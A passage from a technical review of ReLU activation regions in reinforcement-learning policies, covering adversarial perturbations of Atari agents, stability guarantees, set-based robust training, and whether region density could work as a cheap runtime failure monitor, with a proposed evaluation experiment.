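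A single fixed change often did more damage than a change tailored to each state. In JamesBond, the tailored changes made the agent take various wrong actions, which did little harm. The fixed change kept pushing it towards the same action, so it could no longer jump far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the altered decisions switched to one action, and the agent got stuck. Measuring how close each state's decision is to changing doesn't capture this, because the damage depends on the combined effect of the wrong actions.

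A second search method found directions that transferred less reliably. Its changes lowered performance by only 0.12 in BankHeist and 0.02 in JamesBond when applied throughout another episode of the same game.

Korkmaz's analysis of a linear policy suggests why disturbing observations along a single direction can affect a policy in almost every state. If each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, adding a small multiple of one action's weights to the observation raises that action's score by the same amount in every state. A ReLU policy has different weights in each linear region, so if one direction is effective throughout an episode, the weights in many of those regions probably have something in common.

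The results imply that many visited states have a decision boundary nearby in the same direction. They don't show how close the boundary is in other directions, or how many region boundaries lie between a state and the decision boundary.

### Robustness after adversarial training

Adversarial training only partly reduced this weakness. Korkmaz computed changes to observations using ordinary policies, then tested them on policies trained with SA-DDQN, a method that penalises a policy when a small change to the observation could change its decision. Changes computed from the same game still reduced performance by 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong, while random noise reduced it by at most 0.06. Changes computed from a different game reduced it by between 0.24 and 0.66.

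Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested simple image changes that require no knowledge of the policy. These included shifting the screen by a pixel or two, rotating it by a few degrees, blurring it, and changing its brightness. In five games, these changes reduced the performance of ordinary policies by between 0.58 and 1.00, about as much as a deliberate attack did.

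Korkmaz concludes that adversarially trained policies are less robust to such changes than ordinary ones, but the evidence is mixed. Nearly every policy collapsed at the strengths chosen for the main comparison, so most of those results don't show which training method is more robust. Adversarial training helped greatly in one case, blurring in BankHeist, where performance fell by 0.003 for the SA-DDQN policy and by 0.98 for the ordinary one. The tests that varied the strength of the change support Korkmaz's conclusion better. A moderate increase in brightness, between 3.1 and 20 on the scale of the pixel values, made an adversarially trained policy collapse and had a negligible effect on an ordinary one.

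These image changes look small to a person, but shifting a picture by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot, so they don't establish that a decision boundary is close in the usual sense of distance. They suggest that adversarial training can move the boundary away from an observation in the immediate neighbourhood while bringing it closer in other directions, further out.

### Guarantees from the region around an equilibrium

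Many control tasks end at an equilibrium, a state where the system should come to rest. If the equilibrium lies inside a region, a ReLU policy applies a single affine rule close to it. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, use this to prove stability for linear systems. Their proof requires the action at the equilibrium to be zero and every eigenvalue of the closed-loop Jacobian in that region to be smaller than 1 in magnitude. Any trajectory that enters a suitable set within the region then converges to the equilibrium.

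The original version of the worked example fails this test because its equilibrium at x = 0 lies on a region boundary, and the rule to the left of that boundary is unstable.

Karg and Lucia also show how to repair a trained network. They look for the smallest change to the output layer that makes the network match a linear quadratic regulator in the region around the equilibrium. This regulator is a standard linear controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. The repair moves no region boundaries, because the hidden layers determine them. But it changes the rules in the other regions, so the rest of the state space still needs checking.

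Karg and Lucia's test network had 10 hidden units and controlled a system with two state variables. They call the system a double integrator, but their published matrices describe an oscillator. The repair barely changed the trajectories, yet only the repaired network brought the system exactly to its equilibrium. In the repaired region, the closed-loop eigenvalues have a magnitude of about 0.43, so errors eventually shrink by more than half per step. They also proved that every trajectory from a chosen set of starting states enters the stable set within six steps.

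Jouret and colleagues prove a different property, that the system never leaves a safe set. They check that the motion at the set's border never points outwards. Because the motion is affine in each region, they only have to check the corners of each piece of the border. Regions that don't touch the border don't affect the proof. In both methods, safety depends on the rules in a few regions, which an average density along a trajectory can't identify.

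### Sets of states that share an action

For small discrete tasks, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) maps exactly where a policy keeps its decision. The search starts from one state and changes one variable at a time by the smallest possible amount, continuing as long as the policy chooses the same action. The connected set of states it finds is called a robustness region. This is unrelated to an activation region, because its edges are where the action changes.

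One study tested a policy for Taxi before training, halfway through and at the end. In this game, a taxi picks up a passenger at one place on a small grid and drives to another. In a state where the taxi should pick up the passenger, the robustness region had nine states before training, when the policy wrongly drove into a wall. It had three states halfway through and at the end, and these differed only in the destination, which doesn't matter for a pickup. In a state where the taxi should drive south, the region grew from one state halfway through training to 125 at the end.

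A small robustness region can be a sign of competence. A taxi one square away from the passenger should not attempt a pickup, so a good policy must respond to a one-square difference in position. But the same sensitivity causes a mistake if a sensor wrongly reports that the taxi is one square away.

Elashkin and Grumberg also describe a state in a grid navigation task as brittle, because the policy's decision to move forward held in only two states. They did not test whether the agent lost reward after a disturbance there. If the actions in the neighbouring states also lead to the goal, this brittleness is harmless.

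### Training on whole sets of observations

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made policies with continuous actions easier to verify. During training, they pass a whole box of possible observations through the policy instead of individual disturbed observations. This gives a set that contains every action the policy might take, and the training objective penalizes the size of that set.

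If each entry of the observation can be wrong by up to ε, and the box of possible observations lies within one activation region, the range of a single action is 2ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The penalty therefore flattens the policy. When the box spans several regions, units that can switch on or off within it make the calculated set larger than the true one, so training might also push region boundaries away from visited states. The effect on boundaries is a guess, because the study doesn't report region counts.

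Wendl and colleagues tested policy networks with two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 ReLU units, on a navigation task, an inverted pendulum and simple quadrotors. They calculated every state the closed loop could reach under bounded observation errors, and used these states to calculate a guaranteed minimum reward. They could verify these policies under perturbations up to nine times larger than they could for policies trained with other methods.

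The policies were not necessarily nine times more robust, because the calculation overestimates the set of reachable states and may do so more for one policy than for another. Verifying the navigation policy with the researchers' own software took 2 seconds, compared with 423 seconds for a policy with standard training, so part of the gain may come from the policies being easier to analyse. The verified result still covers the whole closed loop and every disturbance within the bound. Policies trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks, but their guaranteed reward was no better than under standard training.

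The most robust policy for the one-dimensional quadrotor flew more slowly and took longer to reach its goal. The verification software can't yet handle robots such as the simulated hopper, so for that task Wendl and colleagues could only show that the policy resisted the disturbances they tried.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured region density and the growth of disturbances on the same policies. The SAC policies that Cohan and colleagues trained for HalfCheetah would be a good starting point, because Young and Pugeault found that SAC was chaotic on a similar robot. One could count the region transitions along each trajectory, estimate its largest Lyapunov exponent, and compare the two across policies with the same architecture.

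A comparison of boundary density with error growth would also have to account for the environment. *Gradients are Not All You Need* gives simulated bodies in contact as an example where the product of Jacobians diverges. A hard foot strike can amplify an error and, at the same moment, carry the state across many region boundaries. Density and error growth would then rise together even if the boundaries did not contribute to the growth. Recalculating the growth with the recorded actions held fixed, so that only the environment's Jacobians remain, would help separate the environment's contribution from the policy's.

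## Whether region measures could serve as cheap warnings

If dense regions and brittle behaviour tended to occur together in trained policies, region density could warn of brittleness even without measuring its cause. The proposal is to compute a score from the network's weights and the states the agent visits, and to raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Anyone who tests region density as a warning should decide in advance whether high or low values count as the warning sign. Steep hidden units could cause high density and dead units could cause low density, so a researcher who had already seen the results could justify either choice.

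The score could have three uses, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Developers could rank whole policies before deployment. The score would have to predict how much reward each policy loses when something disturbs it.
- A monitor could flag risky states during a run. The score would have to predict, step by step, where a small disturbance would do the most harm.
- A monitor could spot inputs unlike the training data. The score would only have to recognise unfamiliar inputs, whether or not the policy handles them well.

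Patel and Montúfar's local complexity suits the first use because it is already an average over a dataset. They also show that the ranks of the weight matrices put an upper limit on it, so part of the calculation needs no states.

A region measure's success at detecting unfamiliar inputs is weak evidence that it can warn of danger. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that unfamiliar inputs are not always dangerous and familiar ones are not always safe. They recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch.

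A region score may also be slow to detect a change in how the environment responds. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, distinguish this kind of change from an agent reaching states it rarely saw in training. If the floor becomes slippery, the network stays the same, so any given state gets the same score as before. A score for single states can detect the change only once the robot has slid into unusual ones. Counting transitions between successive states might detect it sooner, because the transitions themselves change.

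### What each score would cost

The agent already makes one forward pass per step, so a forward pass is a natural unit for measuring computation. For the simulated running robot, with 17 inputs and six torques, the standard policy network with two hidden layers of 256 units uses 17 × 256 + 256 × 256 + 256 × 6 = 71,424 multiplications per pass. The table lists estimates of the computation each score adds.

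| Score | Extra multiplications per step | In forward passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units that differ from the previous step's activation pattern | none, only 512 comparisons | almost 0 |
| Lead of the preferred action, or entropy of the action probabilities | a handful | almost 0 |
| Distance from the average training state, scaled by the spread of the data | about 300 | almost 0 |
| Distance to the nearest of 10,000 stored training states | 170,000 | 2.4 |
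| Exact region transitions since the last step, if five first-layer units switch | 330,000 | 4.6 |
| Jacobian of all six torques | 420,000 | 5.9 |
| Distance to the nearest region boundary, or local complexity from exact gradients | 1.1 million | 16 |
| Sampled local complexity, with 17 directions | 2.4 million | 33 |

Sampling takes the most computation of the options here. Humayun and colleagues introduced it to save computation, but it does so only when there are many inputs. For a 784-pixel image, the exact gradients would take about as much computation as 190 forward passes, while a sample of 25 directions would take about as much as 50.

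A monitor that counts the units that switch among the 34 points around the robot's state could also measure how much the policy's action changes among them. Each point is a slightly disturbed observation, and one more layer of computation gives the action the policy would take there.

An ordinary processor can do a few million multiplications in around a millisecond, so computing these scores is not a serious obstacle for a small policy, and whether they predict anything matters more.

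### Monitors that store activation patterns

The oldest method closely related to the proposal is a monitor for image classifiers. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through a trained network and stored, for each class, the on-off patterns that correctly classified images produced in a layer near the output. When the network is in use, the monitor raises an alarm if a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a chosen number of units. The patterns are stored in a binary decision diagram, a compact structure in which a lookup takes at most one step per monitored unit. These diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the units with the most influence on the output.

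They tested the monitor on a network that misclassified 1.19% of handwritten digits. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Units allowed to differ | Digits flagged | Flagged digits that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

Alarms became more reliable as the tolerance grew, but the monitor then missed most of the errors. For stop signs, with a tolerance of three units, 54.54% of the flagged images were errors. The published percentages fit a test set of 240 images, which would mean that this figure rests on only 11 alarms, 6 of them errors.

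In a follow-up, *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) identifies false alarms from slight input changes as an obstacle to using such monitors. This problem could be worse for a policy, because a moving agent constantly crosses region boundaries during normal behaviour.

The cart policy illustrates two other problems. Suppose the monitor stores the three patterns on the segment from (−1, 1) to (2, 1). In the version with two actions, a move of 0.045 from (0.5, 0.9) changes the action, but the monitor raises no alarm because the pattern there is already stored. If the monitor tolerates a difference of one unit from a stored pattern, it accepts all seven regions and can never raise an alarm.

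It also accepts the state (1000, 1000), where all three units are on, as they are at the end of the segment. The policy there applies a force of 2,496, and "right" leads "left" by 2,497. No region boundary is nearby, so the state would look very safe judged by either region density or the action's lead. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that the outermost regions of a ReLU network extend forever, each with a single affine rule, so a classifier can become arbitrarily confident far from its data. Smooth units may not help, since the output of a GELU network also diverged in both directions in the paper's tests.

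### Boxes around the activations

Recording how large the activations were, as well as which units were on, would catch the cart at (1000, 1000). Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) do this in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. In a fully connected ReLU network, they group the training inputs of each class so that the activation patterns within a group differ in only a few units. For each group, they record the smallest and largest value of every monitored unit's weighted sum. These ranges form the group's box. A new input's score is the number of its weighted sums that fall outside the best-fitting box. At (1000, 1000), all three of the cart's weighted sums would be far outside their recorded ranges.

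Within one activation region, the inputs that fit a box form a convex polytope. If n of the recorded ranges include zero, the box can cover up to 2ⁿ separate polytopes, some of which may be far from any training data. Grouping by activation pattern reduces that number.

Yahiaoui and colleagues ran their main tests on convolutional image classifiers, replacing the on-off pattern with the fraction of positions at which each channel is on. The task was to tell familiar images, which are like the training data, from foreign images, which come from other collections. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. Near foreign images resemble the training data, and far ones are clearly different.

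| Training data and test | Boxes | Distance to nearest training images | Highest class probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.880 | 0.824 | 0.778 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| ImageNet, far | 0.918 | 0.902 | 0.852 |
| ImageNet, near | 0.755 | 0.711 | 0.760 |

Weighting the scores by the predicted probability of each class improved results on the larger collections. This version reached 0.951 on the far ImageNet test, compared with 0.965 for the best competing method.

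The most relevant result for region measures comes from boxes that used only the on-off fractions. They scored 0.958 on the far CIFAR-10 test, more than the combined boxes, but only 0.721 on the near CIFAR-100 test, where ordinary features from the last hidden layer scored 0.796. Knowing which units are on seems more useful for detecting images of a completely different kind than for detecting subtle differences. A robot about to stumble is probably closer to the subtle case.

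These results support only the third use. The tests did not involve policies, and they measured whether an image was foreign rather than whether the network got it wrong.

### Activations in policies checked for safety

Gross and Spieker (2025) studied policies in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state the agent can reach and calculates the exact probability that the agent meets a requirement. They then built a graph in which each node is a unit and each link is the correlation between two units' activations over a set of states. They used standard graph algorithms to find the most central units and to divide the graph into communities of units that tend to vary together.

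The main example was a taxi that has to deliver passengers before it runs out of fuel. The graph for completing one job came from 12 states and the graph for two jobs from 206. Of the 206 states, 22 were critical, meaning that the network's estimates for the best and worst actions differed by at least 100, and the other 184 were non-critical. The communities for critical and non-critical states overlapped by about 93%, and those for one and two jobs by about 97%.

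The central units did show which inputs mattered. When the researchers cut the connections from the passenger's destination and the number of completed jobs, the probability of finishing two jobs fell to 0.25. But the study reports no detection rate, and the large overlap gives little reason to expect this kind of graph to separate risky states from safe ones. The "critical" label also came from the network's own estimates, so even if the graph matched it perfectly, that would not show that the graph predicts lost reward.

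### A cheap score tested against lost reward

The best template for testing a region score at run time is *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024), which studies a different score. That score is meant to predict a moment's true criticality, which the paper defines as the expected drop in discounted reward if the agent takes n random actions before returning to its policy. Measuring true criticality requires many simulated continuations from the same moment, which is too slow during a run. The paper therefore uses a proxy that is quick to compute, the gap between the network's scores for its best and worst actions.

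They compared the two for agents playing the Atari games Pong and Beamrider, with between 1 and 32 random actions. Large gaps are rare, so they sampled some moments at random and others evenly across the range of the proxy. Random sampling also picks up moments when the proxy is low but a mistake would have serious consequences. Earlier evaluations tended to leave these out.

The relationship was noisy. Random actions often caused no loss even when the gap was large, and in Pong the network's estimates of how much some moments mattered were too low. Grushin and colleagues therefore looked up the 95th percentile of the loss at each value of the proxy and used it to calculate a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent could take before the loss was likely to exceed a chosen tolerance. For one Beamrider agent, 47% of losses fell within the 5% of moments with the smallest safety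 margins. A crude score can therefore be useful for choosing which moments to check, even if it predicts individual losses badly.

The gap between the best and worst actions estimates how bad a mistake would be, while the best action's lead over the second-best, divided by the slope of that lead, estimates how easily a small disturbance could cause one. A state is brittle only if a mistake there would be bad and a small disturbance could easily cause it. Region density doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be, so at best it could help estimate how easily a disturbance could cause one.

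### How run length can look like prediction

Suppose a robot crosses two region boundaries per step whether or not it is about to fail. It finishes its task after about 300 steps when it succeeds, and runs out of time at 500 when it fails. Successful runs then have about 600 transitions and failed runs 1,000, so a threshold of 800 separates them perfectly, even though the count reflects only the length of the run. For a walking robot, where failure means falling early, failed runs would have fewer transitions than successful ones.

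Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found this effect in real monitors. Their monitor, FIPER, watches robots that learned from demonstrations. It raises an alarm when recent observations look unfamiliar and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually uncertain. They compared scores summed over a short recent window with scores summed over the whole run so far. The whole-run scores detected failures much later, and they conclude that these scores worked mainly because failed runs last longer.

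In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found something similar in language models that use software tools. Counting the steps in a run detected failures with an AUROC of 0.716, compared with 0.787 for a score based on the model's internal activations. After they corrected for transcript length, the internal score's AUROC fell to 0.679. Longer transcripts indicated failure in airline bookings (AUROC 0.740) but not in retail (0.456).

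Naagarajan and Streif also tested methods for identifying the step where a run went wrong. A rule that always picks the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, because of how people had labelled the data. On failures where replaying the run confirmed the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance. They recommend reporting only a method's gain over the best rule that ignores the content of the run.

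Comparing different times within an episode can mislead in the same way. Suppose a running robot always crosses ten boundaries per step, but covers one unit of distance per step while it accelerates and two once it is up to speed. Its region density then falls from ten boundaries per unit of distance to five. If someone pushes the robot at step 300 and compares the average density before and after, it will be lower afterwards even if the push had no effect.

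The remedy is to compare each disturbed run, at the same time step, with an undisturbed run that has the same random seed. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested 15 detectors this way on six tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. The faults included noisy sensors, missing readings and stuck actuators. In their earlier benchmark on a lunar lander task, matching the time steps had lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54. In the new study, they labelled the later part of normal runs as faulty, and 8 of the 15 detectors detected this nonexistent fault.

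Other precautions in the study would suit a test of region density. Mittag and colleagues chose the strength of each fault before they looked at any detector's results. They treated each policy, rather than each episode or step, as one observation, because steps from the same policy are not independent. They also fixed their three main comparisons in advance.

Their detector contrasts how well a forward model predicts the next state with how well another model reconstructs the previous state. It had the highest AUROC in the benchmark, 0.958, but a control that used only the forward model did about as well and raised alarms slightly sooner, which suggests the contrast added little. Most of the benefit came from averaging the score over 20 steps and correcting for its normal value at each time step. A region score processed the same way might look good for the same reason, so the scores it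 is compared with should be processed that way too.

The benchmark included a detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge, which is roughly related to the Lyapunov exponent. It had the lowest AUROC of the 15 detectors, at 0.630. This does not rule out using error growth to rank policies, because the benchmark only tested whether detectors could detect faults. It also set the strength of a fault by how much the data changed rather than by how much reward the agent lost.

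### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose 1 step in 1,000 precedes a failure, and a monitor catches 90% of those steps but also raises false alarms on 5% of the others. In 100,000 steps, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 safe ones. About 1.8% of its 5,085 alarms are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

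The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common failures are. FIPER caught about 91% of failed runs but also raised an alarm in 35% of successful ones. If one run in 100 fails, about 2.6% of FIPER's alarms would be right. Naagarajan and Streif also found that precision stays low when failures are rare, and suggested using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

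Consecutive alarms often have a single cause, so a supervisor might handle many at once. Even so, a region score would need to be very accurate before an agent could safely stop or change its behaviour at every alarm.

Ranking policies is much easier in this respect. If one policy in five is brittle, about 82% of the alarms from a test with the same error rates would be correct. Developers can also follow up an alarm with a proper stress test, which takes simulation time but endangers nobody.

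### The experiment nobody has run

A useful experiment would be to train perhaps 30 ReLU policies, all with the same architecture, on each of six tasks, some with continuous actions and some with discrete ones, and then freeze them. With 30 policies, a rank correlation between density and lost reward has to exceed about 0.36 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, compared with about 0.65 for ten policies.

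The policies should include some trained adversarially, so that the differences in robustness are large enough to measure. The analysis should compare policies within each training method as well as across methods. Otherwise, the score might only reflect how a policy was trained, which the developers already know.

The disturbances should include a push to the state, a brief sensor error and a small constant shift of every observation, like the shifts Korkmaz used on Atari agents. Sensor noise makes the observed path longer and adds region crossings even if the robot moves exactly as before, so researchers should compute the score on the clean run, before the disturbance. They should choose the size of each disturbance using separate pilot policies, without looking at any region scores.

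The outcome should be lost reward. Following Grushin and colleagues, the researchers would save the simulator at a chosen step, continue once without the disturbance and many times with it, and average the difference in reward. With a discount of 0.99 per step, rewards after the first 459 steps make up about 1% of the total, so each run can stop there. With 30 policies, 200 states per policy and 20 repetitions, this takes about 55 million simulated steps for each task and disturbance. Training 30 policies for two million steps each, as Cohan and colleagues did, takes 60 million.

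Region density would compete with the following scores, all with the same smoothing and the same correction for time:

- the lead of the preferred action, alone and divided by its slope, for discrete actions
- the norm of the Jacobian
- the entropy of the policy, which is uninformative for many PPO policies with continuous actions, because their exploration noise is the same size in every state
- the distance from the training states
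- the change in action at a few randomly disturbed observations
- the time step and the distance covered since the last step

The researchers would also record each policy's undisturbed reward and number of dead units, since either could explain a correlation with density. They would use three of the tasks to make every choice about the score, including its direction, window and threshold, and then test the score on the other three. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type based on its results on the same five tasks they report, so their figures may be somewhat optimistic for a new task.

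Ranking policies and warning at run time need separate tests, because density could pass one and fail the other. The evidence would favour density for ranking policies if its correlation with lost reward had the same sign on all three held-out tasks and if adding it to the best combination of competing scores improved predictions. For use at run time, the 5% of states that density rates as riskiest should account for clearly more of the lost reward than the 5% picked by the best competitor.

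The case for using region measures as warnings would be weaker if their relationship with the outcome changed sign from task to task, or if their predictive advantage disappeared once the analysis included the Jacobian and the distance covered. Finding no advantage would count as evidence against them only if the uncertainty were small enough to rule out a useful one.

Even a good result would apply only to policies that nobody had adjusted to improve their score. A developer required to keep density below a limit could add hidden units that never switch, which would lower the density without making the policy any safer.
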